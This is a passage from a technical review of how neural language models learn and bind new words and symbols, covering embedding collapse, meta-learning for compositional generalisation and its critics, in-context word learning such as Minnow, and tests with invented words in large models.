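These repairs suit logic puzzles better than ordinary language, where a word's embedding normally carries information about its meaning and use. When Lazić and colleagues trained small models on web text, freezing the embeddings made predictions considerably worse. Copy attention made them slightly better, so it looks more practical for a general language model.

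They also found signs of collapse in Gemma 3, a family of Google models with publicly available weights. Its list of 262,144 tokens includes 99 that Google left unused so that developers could give them a purpose later. In the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, the embeddings of these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with one another, against 0.09 for a random sample of ordinary tokens. The effect was weaker in the three larger models, where the figures were 0.23 to 0.33 for unused tokens and 0.01 to 0.03 for ordinary ones.

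Lazić and colleagues then trained the smallest model further on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in fewer than 500 steps when the symbols were letters or English adjectives, but took about 5,000 steps when they were the unused tokens. Collapse may explain the delay, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because letters and adjectives had also appeared far more often in the model's earlier training.

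### Building new words from trained pieces

A language model in everyday use seldom encounters a token it has never trained on, because a new name is almost always split into several familiar ones. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, normally has single characters or bytes on its list as well as longer pieces. If "Dweezil" is not on the list, the tokeniser might divide it into "D", "wee" and "zil", each of which has appeared in many other words. These pieces have well-trained embeddings that are easy to tell apart, and the model can also output them.

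This closely resembles van der Velde and de Kamps's answer to Feldman, in which a listener assembles "Sonnet" from familiar speech sounds. In both cases, a small set of parts can form very many names. With only the 26 letters as tokens, strings of one to five letters give more than 12 million names.

Splitting words into pieces is also a version of the reply that Marcus considered in 1998, and it avoids both of his objections. If the pieces include every character or byte, no word contains an untrained part. Because the model produces one piece at a time, it does not have to blend the patterns of several possible words. Marcus further objected that if a network succeeds because someone chose the right input code, much of the credit belongs to the code. This applies to the tokeniser, but the network still has to learn to treat "D", "wee" and "zil" as one name, assign that name a role, and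 repeat its pieces in order.

Lazić and colleagues examined this task in a small additional study, and knew of no earlier systematic work on it. They used the 26 letters as tokens and strung them together into symbols with roughly the frequencies of English. They trained separate models on logic problems with symbols of up to two, three, four or five letters. They kept half of the symbols of each length for testing, so the test symbols were new but every letter was familiar.

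The models did well on new symbols of the lengths they had trained on, but worse on symbols just one letter longer. Models trained on symbols of up to two or three letters often cut longer ones short. Those trained on up to four or five letters did this less often, but had trouble when the symbol in the question began with the same letters as another, as "abcde" and "abcdf" do. With symbols of five or six letters, models sometimes kept repeating the same group of symbols.

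Lazić, György and Szepesvári had seen large language models shorten long symbols in a similar way in earlier work with Alan Malek and others. Lazić and colleagues point out that the symbols in typical mathematics datasets are short, probably three tokens at most. If this is why models shorten long symbols, training on longer names should help. A tokeniser removes the problem of untrained vectors, but a model can still drop part of a name or confuse it with another, even when every piece of the name appeared in training.

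## Meta-learning for compositionality and its critics

Splitting a name into familiar tokens gives a language model usable vectors for it, but the model must still infer the name's meaning from the surrounding text. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer to infer the meanings of invented words, which changed from one task to the next. They presented the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network combined the words at least as systematically as people did on the same test. Other researchers have since found many cases in which the network does not combine words this systematically.

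### One episode

Meta-learning means training a system on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Lake and Baroni call each small task an episode. The network receives study examples, which pair invented words with rows of coloured discs, and then answers queries made from the same words. One episode has 14 study examples, including these nine:

| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
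| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| blicket wif | pink, pink, pink |
| fep zup dax | red, yellow, red |
| dax kiki blicket | pink, yellow |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red, red, red, pink |

Four of the words name colours, and the other three are function words, which act on the words around them. "Wif" repeats the colour before it three times, "zup" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it.

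"Gazzer" appears only once in the study examples, on its own, like "jump" in SCAN. The queries combine it with the function words. "Gazzer wif" should give three green discs, and "dax zup gazzer" should give yellow, green, yellow. A harder query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". "Gazzer zup fep" gives green, red, green, and "dax wif" gives three yellows. "Kiki" swaps the two groups, so the answer is three yellows followed by green, red, green. This answer has six discs, while no answer in the study examples has more than four.

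In the next episode, "gazzer" might mean pink, or it might be a function word. Training covered 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules. A model that stored "gazzer is green" in its weights would give wrong answers in most of them, so training favours weights that let the model infer the meaning from the study examples. Resetting the embeddings in Lazić and colleagues' logic experiments had a similar purpose, although it changed the word's vector rather than its meaning.

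The network receives the query and all the study examples as one sequence. Its weights stay fixed during testing, so it must store whatever it learns about "gazzer" in its activations. Large language models do the same when they learn a task from examples in a prompt, which is known as in-context learning. The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no components designed specifically for handling symbols.

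### People and networks on the same test

Lake and Baroni gave this task to 25 people, with the words and colours assigned at random. The study examples stayed on the screen, so the participants did not have to memorise them. They answered 80.7% of the queries exactly right, and 72.5% of the queries that needed a longer answer than any in the study examples. A common mistake was to give one disc for each word, as if every word named a colour.

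| Who or what answered | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| Best network, choosing its most likely answer | 100% |
| Best network, answering at random according to its own probabilities | 82.4% |
| Average of ten training runs | 92.9% |
| Same transformer, trained only on the 14 study examples | 0% |
| GPT-4, examples and queries sorted from short to long | 58% |
| GPT-4, examples and queries in random order | 14% |

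The transformer that scored 0% had the same design as the successful network, so the difference came from the training. Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 in 2023 without training it on the task. Language models have improved greatly since then, so its scores are now of historical interest.

The close match between 82.4% and 80.7% is less impressive because Lake and Baroni chose the proportions of correct and incorrect answers in training to resemble people's results. They gave the network the correct answer to a training query 80% of the time and a typical human error the other 20%. The network predicted people's individual answers well, but a symbolic model with the same error tendencies did equally well. The network had a clear advantage only on another task, in which people guessed the meanings of words without any examples, and it had trained on other participants' guesses for that task.

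Lake and Baroni also adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by swapping the meanings of words between episodes. The error rate on SCAN's "jump" test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same transformer with ordinary training. On the lexical types in COGS, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. The swapping required them to decide in advance which words could exchange meanings, such as the 406 common nouns in COGS. Gordon and colleagues had built a similar assumption about interchangeable words into the network itself, whereas Lake and Baroni put it into the training data. Their network still failed every test that required longer action sequences or new sentence structures.

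### Strings that the best network gets wrong

The perfect score was based on only ten queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the same study examples and rules but generated 100 other query strings. They tested the best of the networks trained only on correct answers, giving it each string under every possible assignment of words and colours. The network got 51 strings right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

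In the words of the episode above, one of the difficult strings is "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which differs in only one word from "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", one of the original ten queries. The network gave the correct answer, three greens followed by yellow, green, yellow, 46% of the time. Another 24% of its answers began and ended with yellow, which would be right if "zup" applied to everything after it, although the study examples show it acting only on single colours. If both readings count, the network scored 70%.

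Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the study examples might be responsible for the failure. Shuffling them raised the score to 86% on the generous count and 64% on the strict one. Almost all the remaining answers put two yellows together at the end, which no grouping of the words can produce. The fixed order therefore explained part of the failure, but a network that had learned the rules should not depend on the order of the examples.

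Accuracy also depended on which colour the held-out word named. With the examples in fixed order, the network gave the strictly correct answer 62% of the time when that colour was green, but only 16% when it was yellow. After shuffling, accuracy ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. The colours are arbitrary labels, so a mechanism that treated all fillers alike, such as Smolensky's multiplication, should do no worse with yellow than with the others.

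Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the number of times that "wif" repeats a colour. In training, every function word had produced between two and eight discs for single-colour inputs. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in this range, though less reliably for longer repetitions, which were rarer in training. It failed when the colour had to appear nine times and when it had to appear only once. It could not reproduce such answers even when they were in the study examples.

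The network may have failed at nine partly because it had never produced more than eight discs. That does not explain its failure at one. It also does not explain why a new network, which Goodale and Mascarenhas trained on shorter and longer rules but none of length four, was unreliable at four. They expected people to fill such a gap easily, but did not test this.

Lake and Baroni said in 2023 that their method works only when a new episode resembles those in training, so they had broadly anticipated the failures at one and nine. The sensitivity to colour and the 49 strings with errors are more damaging, because they occurred with rules on which the network had been reported to be perfectly systematic.

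### Familiar rules with new labels

The network's success on new episodes also depends on how much they differ from the training episodes. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni kept out of training to check the network's progress. When they ignored the names of the words and colours, they found that 179 of these episodes used a combination of function rules already in the training set. The network could do well on those 179 by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out which word goes with which rule.

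Woydt and colleagues also looked at the episode with the lowest score, where 41% of the network's answers were right. One word in the episode doubles what comes before it and another triples it. The doubling word appears in only one study example, together with the tripling word, and the answer has six discs. Other examples show what the tripling word does, so a careful reader can work out that the other word doubles. The network often treated the doubling word as another word for tripling.

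Woydt and colleagues blamed this partly on the requirement to answer in one go. The network has no chance to propose a rule, check it against the study examples and correct it. They argued that a successful system should be able to do this, and cited language models trained to reason in steps as progress towards it.

In November 2026, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues published a larger set of tests in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They trained their own copy of the network, which scored 95.2% on the 200 episodes. By their count, 178 of the episodes reuse a combination of rules from training, 21 combine trained rules in a new way, and only one contains a new kind of rule.

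Lake and Baroni had some evidence that the network could go further. They tested it on 26 rules absent from training, such as one that takes two colours and arranges them in a particular pattern of eight discs, and it scored over 99%. Willkomm and colleagues got a similar result with a different set of long rules, on which their network scored 95%. They pointed out that each long rule takes only single colours as inputs, so the network can copy the pattern from a study example and substitute the new colours.

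Accuracy was much lower when the test rules lacked a property that all the training rules shared. In training, function words always came after their first input, as in "dax wif". When a function word came first, as in "wif dax", or took three inputs, accuracy on new queries was between 13% and 45%, although the study examples demonstrated the rule just as often.

In training, a colour word always stood for exactly one disc. In another test, Willkomm and colleagues used "dax" to mean blue followed by yellow, and showed it only in combination with other words. The network reproduced all of those examples correctly, but when asked for "dax" alone, it gave one disc. It had learned to work out new meanings for words, but only meanings of the kind it had practised.

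Willkomm and colleagues' strongest result involves no new kind of rule. Two function words each join the groups on either side, and one also reverses the order of the groups. The study examples showed both words alone and in combination. The queries then used the reversing word, the other word and the reversing word again, and the network got none of them right. When the researchers asked for the inner part first, then supplied its answer and asked for the last step, the network got both right in 98.8% of cases. Its answers to the full queries mostly matched what it would have given if all three words had been the reversing word.

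This failure is close to the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because the network can do each part but cannot combine them. The network succeeded when it was given the inner answer, so a network that wrote down its intermediate results might get the whole query right, as Woydt and colleagues' argument about answering in one go implies. The result counts against the claim that the network applies rules systematically, but not yet against the claim that it resembles people, because nobody has given people these queries.

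### Old tokens with new meanings

Another objection, which would apply even if the network made no mistakes, is that its vocabulary is closed. It has vectors for eight words and six colours, and Goodale and Mascarenhas pointed out that there is no way to add more vectors during testing, because the network's weights are frozen. "Gazzer" is new to a participant in the experiment, but it appeared in most of the network's training episodes. Across those episodes it named different colours and served as an input to many function words. The network has therefore already seen both the word and its role, and only the word's meaning in the current episode is new.

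Baroni described the result more broadly in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, a summary for ICREA, the Catalan institution that employs him. In his example, a network that has already learned "twice" is given the new verb "to tiktok" and immediately understands "to tiktok twice". This describes the aim of the method well, but in the experiments every new "verb" was a token with a trained vector. A token absent from training would have the problems Lazić and colleagues found, such as having almost the same vector as every other unseen token.

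Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their network cannot produce new symbols, and suggested adding a pointer, similar to the copying mechanisms used for COGS. A pointer would let the network produce a new word, but the network would still need a distinct vector to recognise it.

The closed vocabulary matters less for a language model that builds names from familiar pieces, because "Sonnet" is then also a set of old tokens with a new meaning. With its weights fixed, the 2023 network can hold a temporary meaning in its activations and combine it with a known function word, which is part of what Feldman's listener has to do. However, each of its words was a single token, so it never had to keep several pieces together as one name. Minnow, a later method, uses similar episodes to teach language models to use new words in ordinary sentences.

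### Does practice answer Fodor and Pylyshyn?

Goodale and Mascarenhas wanted an explanation of systematicity, which even perfect behaviour would not have provided. In Chalmers's version of this demand, systems should reliably become systematic under normal conditions. Lake and Baroni's ten training runs are relevant here. They averaged 92.9%, though some trained much less successfully than others. But children do not normally learn from 100,000 artificial grammars, and Lake and Baroni said their procedure was not a realistic account of development. They thought the general principle might be realistic, since children also become better at learning words as they grow older.

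Irie and Lake (2024) developed this principle into a general defence of neural networks in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. Ordinary training rewards a network for getting its training examples right, but gives it no reason to combine known parts in new ways and no practice at doing so. In their view, failures on tests such as SCAN therefore led researchers to underestimate what networks can learn.

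Irie and Lake applied the same reasoning to other old criticisms of neural networks. A network that learns one task after another often loses the earlier ones, because the usual training objective measures only performance on the current task. Meta-learning can include performance on the earlier tasks in the objective. They made similar arguments about learning from a few examples and reasoning in several steps. They also suggested that large language models get some of this practice by chance, because predicting varied text often requires a model to use information from earlier in the same text.

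Willkomm and colleagues replied that more practice extends the range of structures a network can handle but guarantees nothing beyond that range. Training on the three-word combinations that their network failed on would add more practised combinations, but a systematic network should have been able to derive these from their parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar point about networks whose designers add a node for every related sentence.

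The network's need for practice does not in itself distinguish it from people, who spend years learning to talk and calculate. The important difference is how far the skill extends beyond the practised cases. Lake returned to the comparison with people in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors argued that networks and people look similar when held to the same standard, because people also make unsystematic errors. On their account, symbolic rules describe the problems a mind has to solve, while neural networks describe how it approximately solves them. They accepted that a gap remains, and that small changes such as a misspelling can still alter a language model's behaviour unexpectedly.

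The method has also worked outside language. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaced words with objects on a ten-by-ten grid. In one episode, objects of a certain shape might rotate, objects of a certain colour might move right, and objects with a particular neighbour might grow to the left. The study examples show each change separately and in pairs. The query then shows an object to which all three apply.

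A transformer with 5.7 million parameters got 78.26% of the queries exactly right on the main data split and averaged 86.73% over four splits. Mondorf and colleagues excluded the test episodes' combinations of three changes from the training queries, which makes this a stricter test of new combinations than most of Lake and Baroni's 200 episodes. Three general language models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, scored below 3%, but they had not trained on the task. A model with 8 billion parameters, specialised for grid puzzles, scored 0.70% with its weights fixed. Further training on the study examples from the test episodes raised its score to 78.20%, about the same as the small transformer achieved without changing any weights at test time.

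Its success depended on the pairs, however. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the pairs from the study examples, leaving only single changes, the average score fell to 21%, with large differences between the four divisions. Removing the single changes instead lowered it only to 75%. The network could usually generalise from two changes to three, but seldom from one to three. Willkomm and colleagues see this as the same dependence on practised combinations that they found with words. They propose training on a much wider range of grammars to find out whether the failures disappear or move to combinations that are still unpractised.

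## Learning to use a new word from a few sentences

Anyone who reads "John saw a cute little wompamuck hiding behind a tree" will picture a small animal, although the word is made up. McClelland (2018), in *A computational cognitive neuroscience perspective on word meaning in context*, used this sentence to separate two tasks. The reader has to infer what "wompamuck" means here, and then store that meaning so that the word is familiar next time.

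A trained language model can learn a new word in two ways. Researchers can train a vector for the word while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, or the model can infer how to use the word from its input, with no change to any weight.

### Training a vector for one word

In *One-Shot and Few-Shot Learning of Word Embeddings*, Lampinen and McClelland (2017) tested the first method on a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. They credited the idea to Rumelhart and Todd, who in 1993 taught a small network about a new input by training only the connections from that input to the first hidden layer.

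Lampinen and McClelland chose a word that occurred 20 times in a collection of more than 40,000 sentences, removed those 20 sentences, and trained the network on the rest. They set the word's starting vector to the average of the vectors of the other words in its sentence. They then froze every other weight and adjusted the new vector over 100 passes through one to ten of the removed sentences, keeping ten others for the test.

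They repeated this with 100 different words, using ten training sentences for each. For every word, the trained vector gave better predictions than the starting average. On average, the trained vectors did about as well as training the whole network with the sentences included from the beginning. However, the network started to predict the new word too often, which made its predictions on ordinary text up to 1% worse. Mixing in 100 sentences without the word reduced this effect to at most 0.06%.

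The network had separate vectors for reading a word and for predicting it, and after one sentence almost all the improvement came from the vector for predicting. The network had learned where the word was likely to occur, but reading the word barely helped it predict what came next. Lampinen and McClelland suggested several reasons, including that the other words in a sentence already provide some of the information that the new word provides about its context.

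Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, applied the method to a modern model, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Each new word described a kind of answer, such as a single-sentence reply. To teach the model that word, they added a request for an answer of the kind it named to 700 questions, and trained the word's vector on single-sentence replies. Across seven such words, the vectors moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples.

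The model could also use these words in ways it had not practised. After training only on requests with one new word at a time, it could usually follow a request that combined two of them or negated one. It could sometimes explain them too. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking the unmodified model for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" looks like a mistaken synonym. However, the model could only read the new words, not write them.

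### Why Feldman's question is about context

Training a vector gives the network new weights for a word before it has to use that word. Feldman objected that a listener has no such connections for Sonnet when the sentence arrives, so this method adds the ones he said were missing. It is also too slow, since Lampinen and McClelland's network needed 100 passes, while Feldman's listener can answer after hearing one sentence. The method does show that most of a trained network can stay unchanged once a word has a suitable vector, but only learning from context tests whether the network can use a new word without changing its weights.

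McClelland thought that understanding a new word in context differs only in degree from understanding a familiar one. People who had heard that a camper petted an animal could recall the sentence when given the cue "something friendly", but not "something ferocious". The reverse was true when the sentence said that the camper had escaped from the animal. Listeners therefore build a particular meaning for "animal" in each sentence. A new word such as "wompamuck" is an extreme case, because the word itself contributes very little to the meaning.

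He also described evidence that people can use new information without storing it for long. In 1953, surgeons removed Henry Molaison's medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, he could talk with a visitor for half an hour and have no memory of the meeting when the visitor returned after a minute or two away. Yet he could follow an explanation of his operation and ask sensible questions about it. Neural activity alone may not be enough for this, because McClelland's account also includes rapid changes in synapses that soon fade. A language model with fixed weights is in a similar position to Molaison, since it keeps nothing about a new word once the text that introduced it is no longer in the input.

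In an early demonstration of learning from context in 2020, OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each one in a sentence. The prompt began with one worked example written by a person. When GPT-3 was told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote about owning one that was a gift from an uncle. When it was told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it used the past tense "screeghed", though a little awkwardly. OpenAI's researchers judged all five of its sentences at least plausible. However, the definitions showed whether each word was a noun or a verb, and the five sentences were illustrations rather than a controlled test.

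Some models learn better this way than others. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of each new kind of answer in the prompt instead of training a vector. The small Gemma model did far worse than it had with trained vectors, but Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well.

### Minnow

In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically to learn words from context. Their method, Minnow, resembles Lake and Baroni's, which uses episodes with changing word meanings, but Minnow uses ordinary sentences.

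Each episode contains five sentences that share a word, such as "ski". A placeholder token replaces the word in all five, so the model has to predict sentences about Susie learning to do something last winter, and about people doing it on snowy mountains, without seeing "ski". The same placeholder stands for a different word in the next episode, so the model can't store a meaning for it or infer one from its spelling. Because the model predicts the whole sequence, it practises using the word in each sentence after the first, based on the sentences before it.

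Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two collections of text. The first was speech to North American children, with 5.8 million training tokens and 7,790 words to be learned through episodes. The second mixed such speech with children's books, adult conversation and encyclopedia articles, and had 7.8 million training tokens and 15,821 words to be learned this way. A child hears roughly 3 to 12 million words a year, so both collections are within the range of one year's experience. The researchers kept each test word out of the rest of the training text, so these words were entirely new to the model.

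In the main test, the model received four sentences for each of four new words, then had to decide which word belonged in another sentence. Guessing would give 25%. The comparison was with Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has about 80 to 90 times as many parameters as the small models and had trained on vastly more text:

| Model | Speech to children | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained with Minnow | 72% | 77% |
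| Llama-3 8B, with "dax" as the new word | 71% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B, with the new word deleted | 58% | 70% |
| Llama-3 8B after Minnow training | 79% | 87% |

The small models did about as well as Llama, which is impressive given how little text they had. But the third row shows that much of the task requires no word learning. A sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow, so a model can often match them by topic alone. Including "dax" added only 13 points to Llama's score on speech to children and 8 points on the mixed text.

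A test of grammatical category removed this shortcut. The model saw one sentence for each of two words, such as "A dax needs two people" for a noun and "She dax at the group" for a verb (the Minnow models saw the placeholder instead of "dax"). It then had to choose which word fitted an unrelated sentence, such as one about sitting in the dax. Llama scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Minnow training raised its score to 83%. The small model trained on mixed text averaged 77%, but many words in the test sentences were outside its vocabulary, which may have made the task easier.

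This is close to the ability in Feldman's example. The only sentence that introduced the noun used it as a subject, and the model accepted it after a preposition in another sentence. However, the test only required the model to judge that a noun belonged there, not to identify who did what to whom.

Wang and colleagues froze all of Llama except the vectors of two tokens, the placeholder and a marker between sentences. Because Llama still improved, the frozen weights must already have been able to work out a word's category from one sentence. Training gave Llama a token that it could treat as an unknown word, whereas the spelling of "dax" may have suggested a meaning. Minnow thus trains one vector for unknown words in general, and the context supplies the meaning of each word.

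OpenAI's GPT-4o compared new sentences written by the models. On words from the mixed text, it chose the sentence from the Minnow version of Llama 52% of the time and the original's 32% of the time, and the rest were ties. It also chose Minnow's sentences more often, by 47% to 41%, when the comparison used a version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions. On a set of invented concepts, however, it chose that version's sentences more often without Minnow, by 52% to 36%.

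The sentences the models wrote varied in quality. Given four old-fashioned sentences in which cauldrons, kettles and a current "bubbled", the Minnow model wrote that a boy looked into a pot and saw that it bubbled and boiled away. The original Llama used the word as a noun. For "Grimm", though, the Minnow model only changed one preposition in an example it was given.

Most of the test words were real, so Llama may sometimes have recognised "Hittites" or "Grimm" from the surrounding sentences instead of learning a new word. The small models trained from scratch could not have done this. Minnow also handles only one new word at a time. If both names in "Sonnet thanked Dweezil" were new, the same placeholder would replace both, and the model could not tell them apart. A tokeniser that splits names into familiar pieces avoids this problem.

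### What small models miss without such practice

Ordinary training on a narrow set of sentences gave much poorer results in Cacioli (2026), *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*. The study concerned a habit children develop by about age two. After learning that balls are round and blocks are square, they expect any new name for an object to go with a particular shape.

Cacioli trained transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The invented word for shape, "mundi", was the same for every blicket, while the words for colour and texture varied. The study used 32 kinds of object and 120 training runs. When choosing between two shapes for a noun, the models were always right for nouns from training but scored 50% to 52% for new nouns, which is no better than guessing.

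That second score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test gave the models a new noun without an example of the object, then counted only one shape as correct. Even a child who firmly expected zulls to share a shape could not know which shape that was.

A smaller test was fairer because it first gave the models a sentence describing a zull. The correct shape's average position in their rankings then improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat the shape they had just read, without connecting it to zulls.

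Cacioli traced part of the problem to the vectors. The new nouns produced almost identical activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.999, so the models could hardly distinguish a zull from any other new object, much as in Lazić and colleagues' experiments with unseen tokens. When he gave the new nouns the vectors of trained nouns, their activations were no longer almost identical. Cacioli thought larger models were unlikely to do better, because scores did not improve between 3.4 and 25.6 million parameters. That range is too narrow to support the prediction. Llama-3 8B is more than 300 times larger than the largest of these models, and its training text was far more varied than a few sentence patterns.

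New verbs are harder than new nouns because each verb brings its own roles. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models the verb "blorked" in active sentences and tested them on passive ones. In one experiment, the things that blorked were always white and the things they blorked were always red, a pattern that matches no English verb. Learners had to work out that the red thing comes first in "the … has been blorked by the …". Some active sentences in the training put the object first, so a rule based only on word order would fail.

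The 40 people in this experiment were about as accurate in the passive as in the active, as were 40 others who learned a version in which buildings blorked vehicles. All the models did worse in the passive in both versions. Some, including Google's early model BERT and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, succeeded when people blorked drinks. Wilson and Frank concluded that these models had treated "blorked" like "drank" or "sipped", whose passives they had already learned, while people could use the grammatical pattern without knowing what the verb meant.

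The comparison somewhat overstates how well people do, since Wilson and Frank excluded 16 of 56 participants from the first experiment and 22 of 62 from the second, mostly for failing to learn the active sentences. More importantly, the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and all the models learned the verb through further training rather than from a prompt. The results are therefore evidence of how small models generalise after fine-tuning, not of a limit on what a current large model can do with a verb it has just read.

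### Invented words in larger models

Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, introduced invented words to larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in the prompt. They began with coercion, in which the rest of a sentence gives a word a different meaning. In "I drank the bottle", for example, "bottle" means the bottle's contents.

Four sentences introduced each word. Jim rinsed a glempkit, put it on the stove, corked it and lifted it by the rim, so a glempkit must be a container. He blended a tropmir with milk and spread it on dough, so a tropmir must be a substance. The model then had to choose whether "Then he sipped the glempkit" or "Then he chipped the tropmir" was the more natural ending. English speakers readily use a container to mean its contents, but seldom use a substance to mean its container, and two human judges preferred endings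 like the glempkit one in 94% of cases.

The other experiment concerned adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid". English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", even though "the sleeping cat" is fine. In a 2011 study, Boyd and Goldberg had found that people partly extend this ban to invented adjectives of the same form. Bonial and colleagues tested models on words such as "asneld", which resembles "asleep", and "blelming", which does not:

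| | Preferred the container as contents | Put words like "asneld" before the noun | Put words like "blelming" before the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 75% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 70% | 58% |

On coercion, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B came fairly close to the human judges, while the other two models were only slightly better than chance. How much the models differ is uncertain, because the researchers scored Qwen by the probability it gave each sentence and asked the others to choose. The invented noun was always the object of the verb, so this was a test of a new meaning rather than a new role.

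None of the models followed the human pattern with the invented adjectives. GPT-5.4 largely followed the ban for real words, putting adjectives like "asleep" before the noun 22.5% of the time, against 95% for ordinary adjectives. When the researchers asked it to classify the invented adjectives, it correctly identified 19 of 20 words like "asneld" as restricted, but its choices between sentences did not reflect this.

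Bonial and colleagues attributed the difference to the kind of evidence involved. A model can learn to interpret "sipped the glempkit" from sentences it has seen, but it can learn the ban on "the asleep cat" only from the absence of such phrases. Their comparison with people is imperfect, because Boyd and Goldberg's participants produced their own descriptions, while the models chose between written sentences. People also applied the ban only weakly to invented words, putting them before the noun 62% of the time.

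Marcus expected a network to be unable to move a new word into a position where the word had not appeared in training. These models made the opposite error, moving new adjectives into such a position too freely.

The same study included invented verbs. The prompt described a baker who "blesped" a loaf in exchange for coins, or a conveyor belt that "brulmed" boxes across a warehouse. English allows both "sold her the loaf" and "sold the loaf to her", but with a verb like "pulled" only the second pattern is natural. The prompt's descriptions used neither pattern. GPT-5.4 chose the first pattern, as in "Sarah blesped her sister the document", 32.5% of the time for verbs like "blesped" and 20% of the time for verbs like "brulmed". It therefore extended the distinction to new verbs, but less strongly than with real ones (37.5% for verbs like "sold" and 15% for verbs like "pulled"). According to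 Bonial and colleagues, Misra and Kim found in 2024 that models could extend a new verb to one of these patterns after training on it in the other.

Other tests show that large models can learn new expressions from a prompt. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could interpret invented idioms, such as "to wink at Pringles", in rearranged sentences after reading a definition and an example. *KoAGE* (2026) tested commercial models on recent Korean words and found that providing one sentence that used the word raised scores by 13 to 21 points, depending on the type of word. Existing knowledge can interfere with this learning. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) found that models were less likely to use an invented name for a pictured object if the object already had a familiar one, a tendency also seen in children.

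None of these experiments introduces an invented name to a large model in one role and then tests the model on that name in another, which would be the closest match to Feldman's example. It would be surprising if large models failed, because they routinely work with stories about invented characters and code full of names a programmer has just made up. A controlled test would introduce two unfamiliar names as subjects, then use each as the giver in some sentences and the recipient in others, and ask who gave what to whom. With two new names, the model couldn't find the answer simply by picking out the unfamiliar word.

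## How trained language models bind words to roles

A language model can read "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then answer "Who loves pie?" without any change to its weights, so the information that Ann goes with pie must be in its activations. Researchers have learned a good deal about how the activations represent this information, mostly by altering them and seeing how the answers change.

### Temporary links through fixed weights

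A transformer passes information between positions through its attention heads. At each position, a head multiplies the current vector x by three trained matrices:

query = W_Q x, key = W_K x, value = W_V x

The value is the information that a position can pass on, and the match between queries and keys determines where it goes. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with the key of every position up to that point, and divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. To turn these scores into weights that add up to 1, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Its output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

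Suppose a head's keys indicate which clause a name is in, with (1, 0) for Pete and (0, 1) for Ann. Suppose also that the question about pie produces the query (0, 4). Without the division by √d, the scores are 0 for Pete and 4 for Ann. Since e⁰ is 1 and e⁴ is about 54.6, Ann's value gets a weight of 54.6/55.6, or about 98%. With the same three matrices, a question about jam could produce the query (4, 0), which would give Pete's value the 98% weight instead.

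Attention therefore does a similar job to the gates in van der Velde and de Kamps's blackboard. The routes between positions exist before the model receives a sentence, and the sentence determines which of them carry information. Because the routes link positions rather than particular words, they can also carry information about a new name, as long as the matrices can work with its vector.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of matching in a single trained attention head. The head received 16 vectors, each containing a label and two hidden features, and another vector that shared its features with just one of the 16. It had to find the match and output its label, and got 99% right in most versions of the task. The researchers then found the parts of the keys that carried the features, and swapped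 them between the matching vector's key and another vector's key. This moved all the attention to the other vector, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less.

### Binding tags

A pattern that a researcher can read from a network's activations may play no part in its behaviour, as van der Velde and de Kamps argued about synchrony. An intervention like the exchange of keys avoids this problem because researchers change the activations that a proposed mechanism depends on and check whether the network's answers change as expected.

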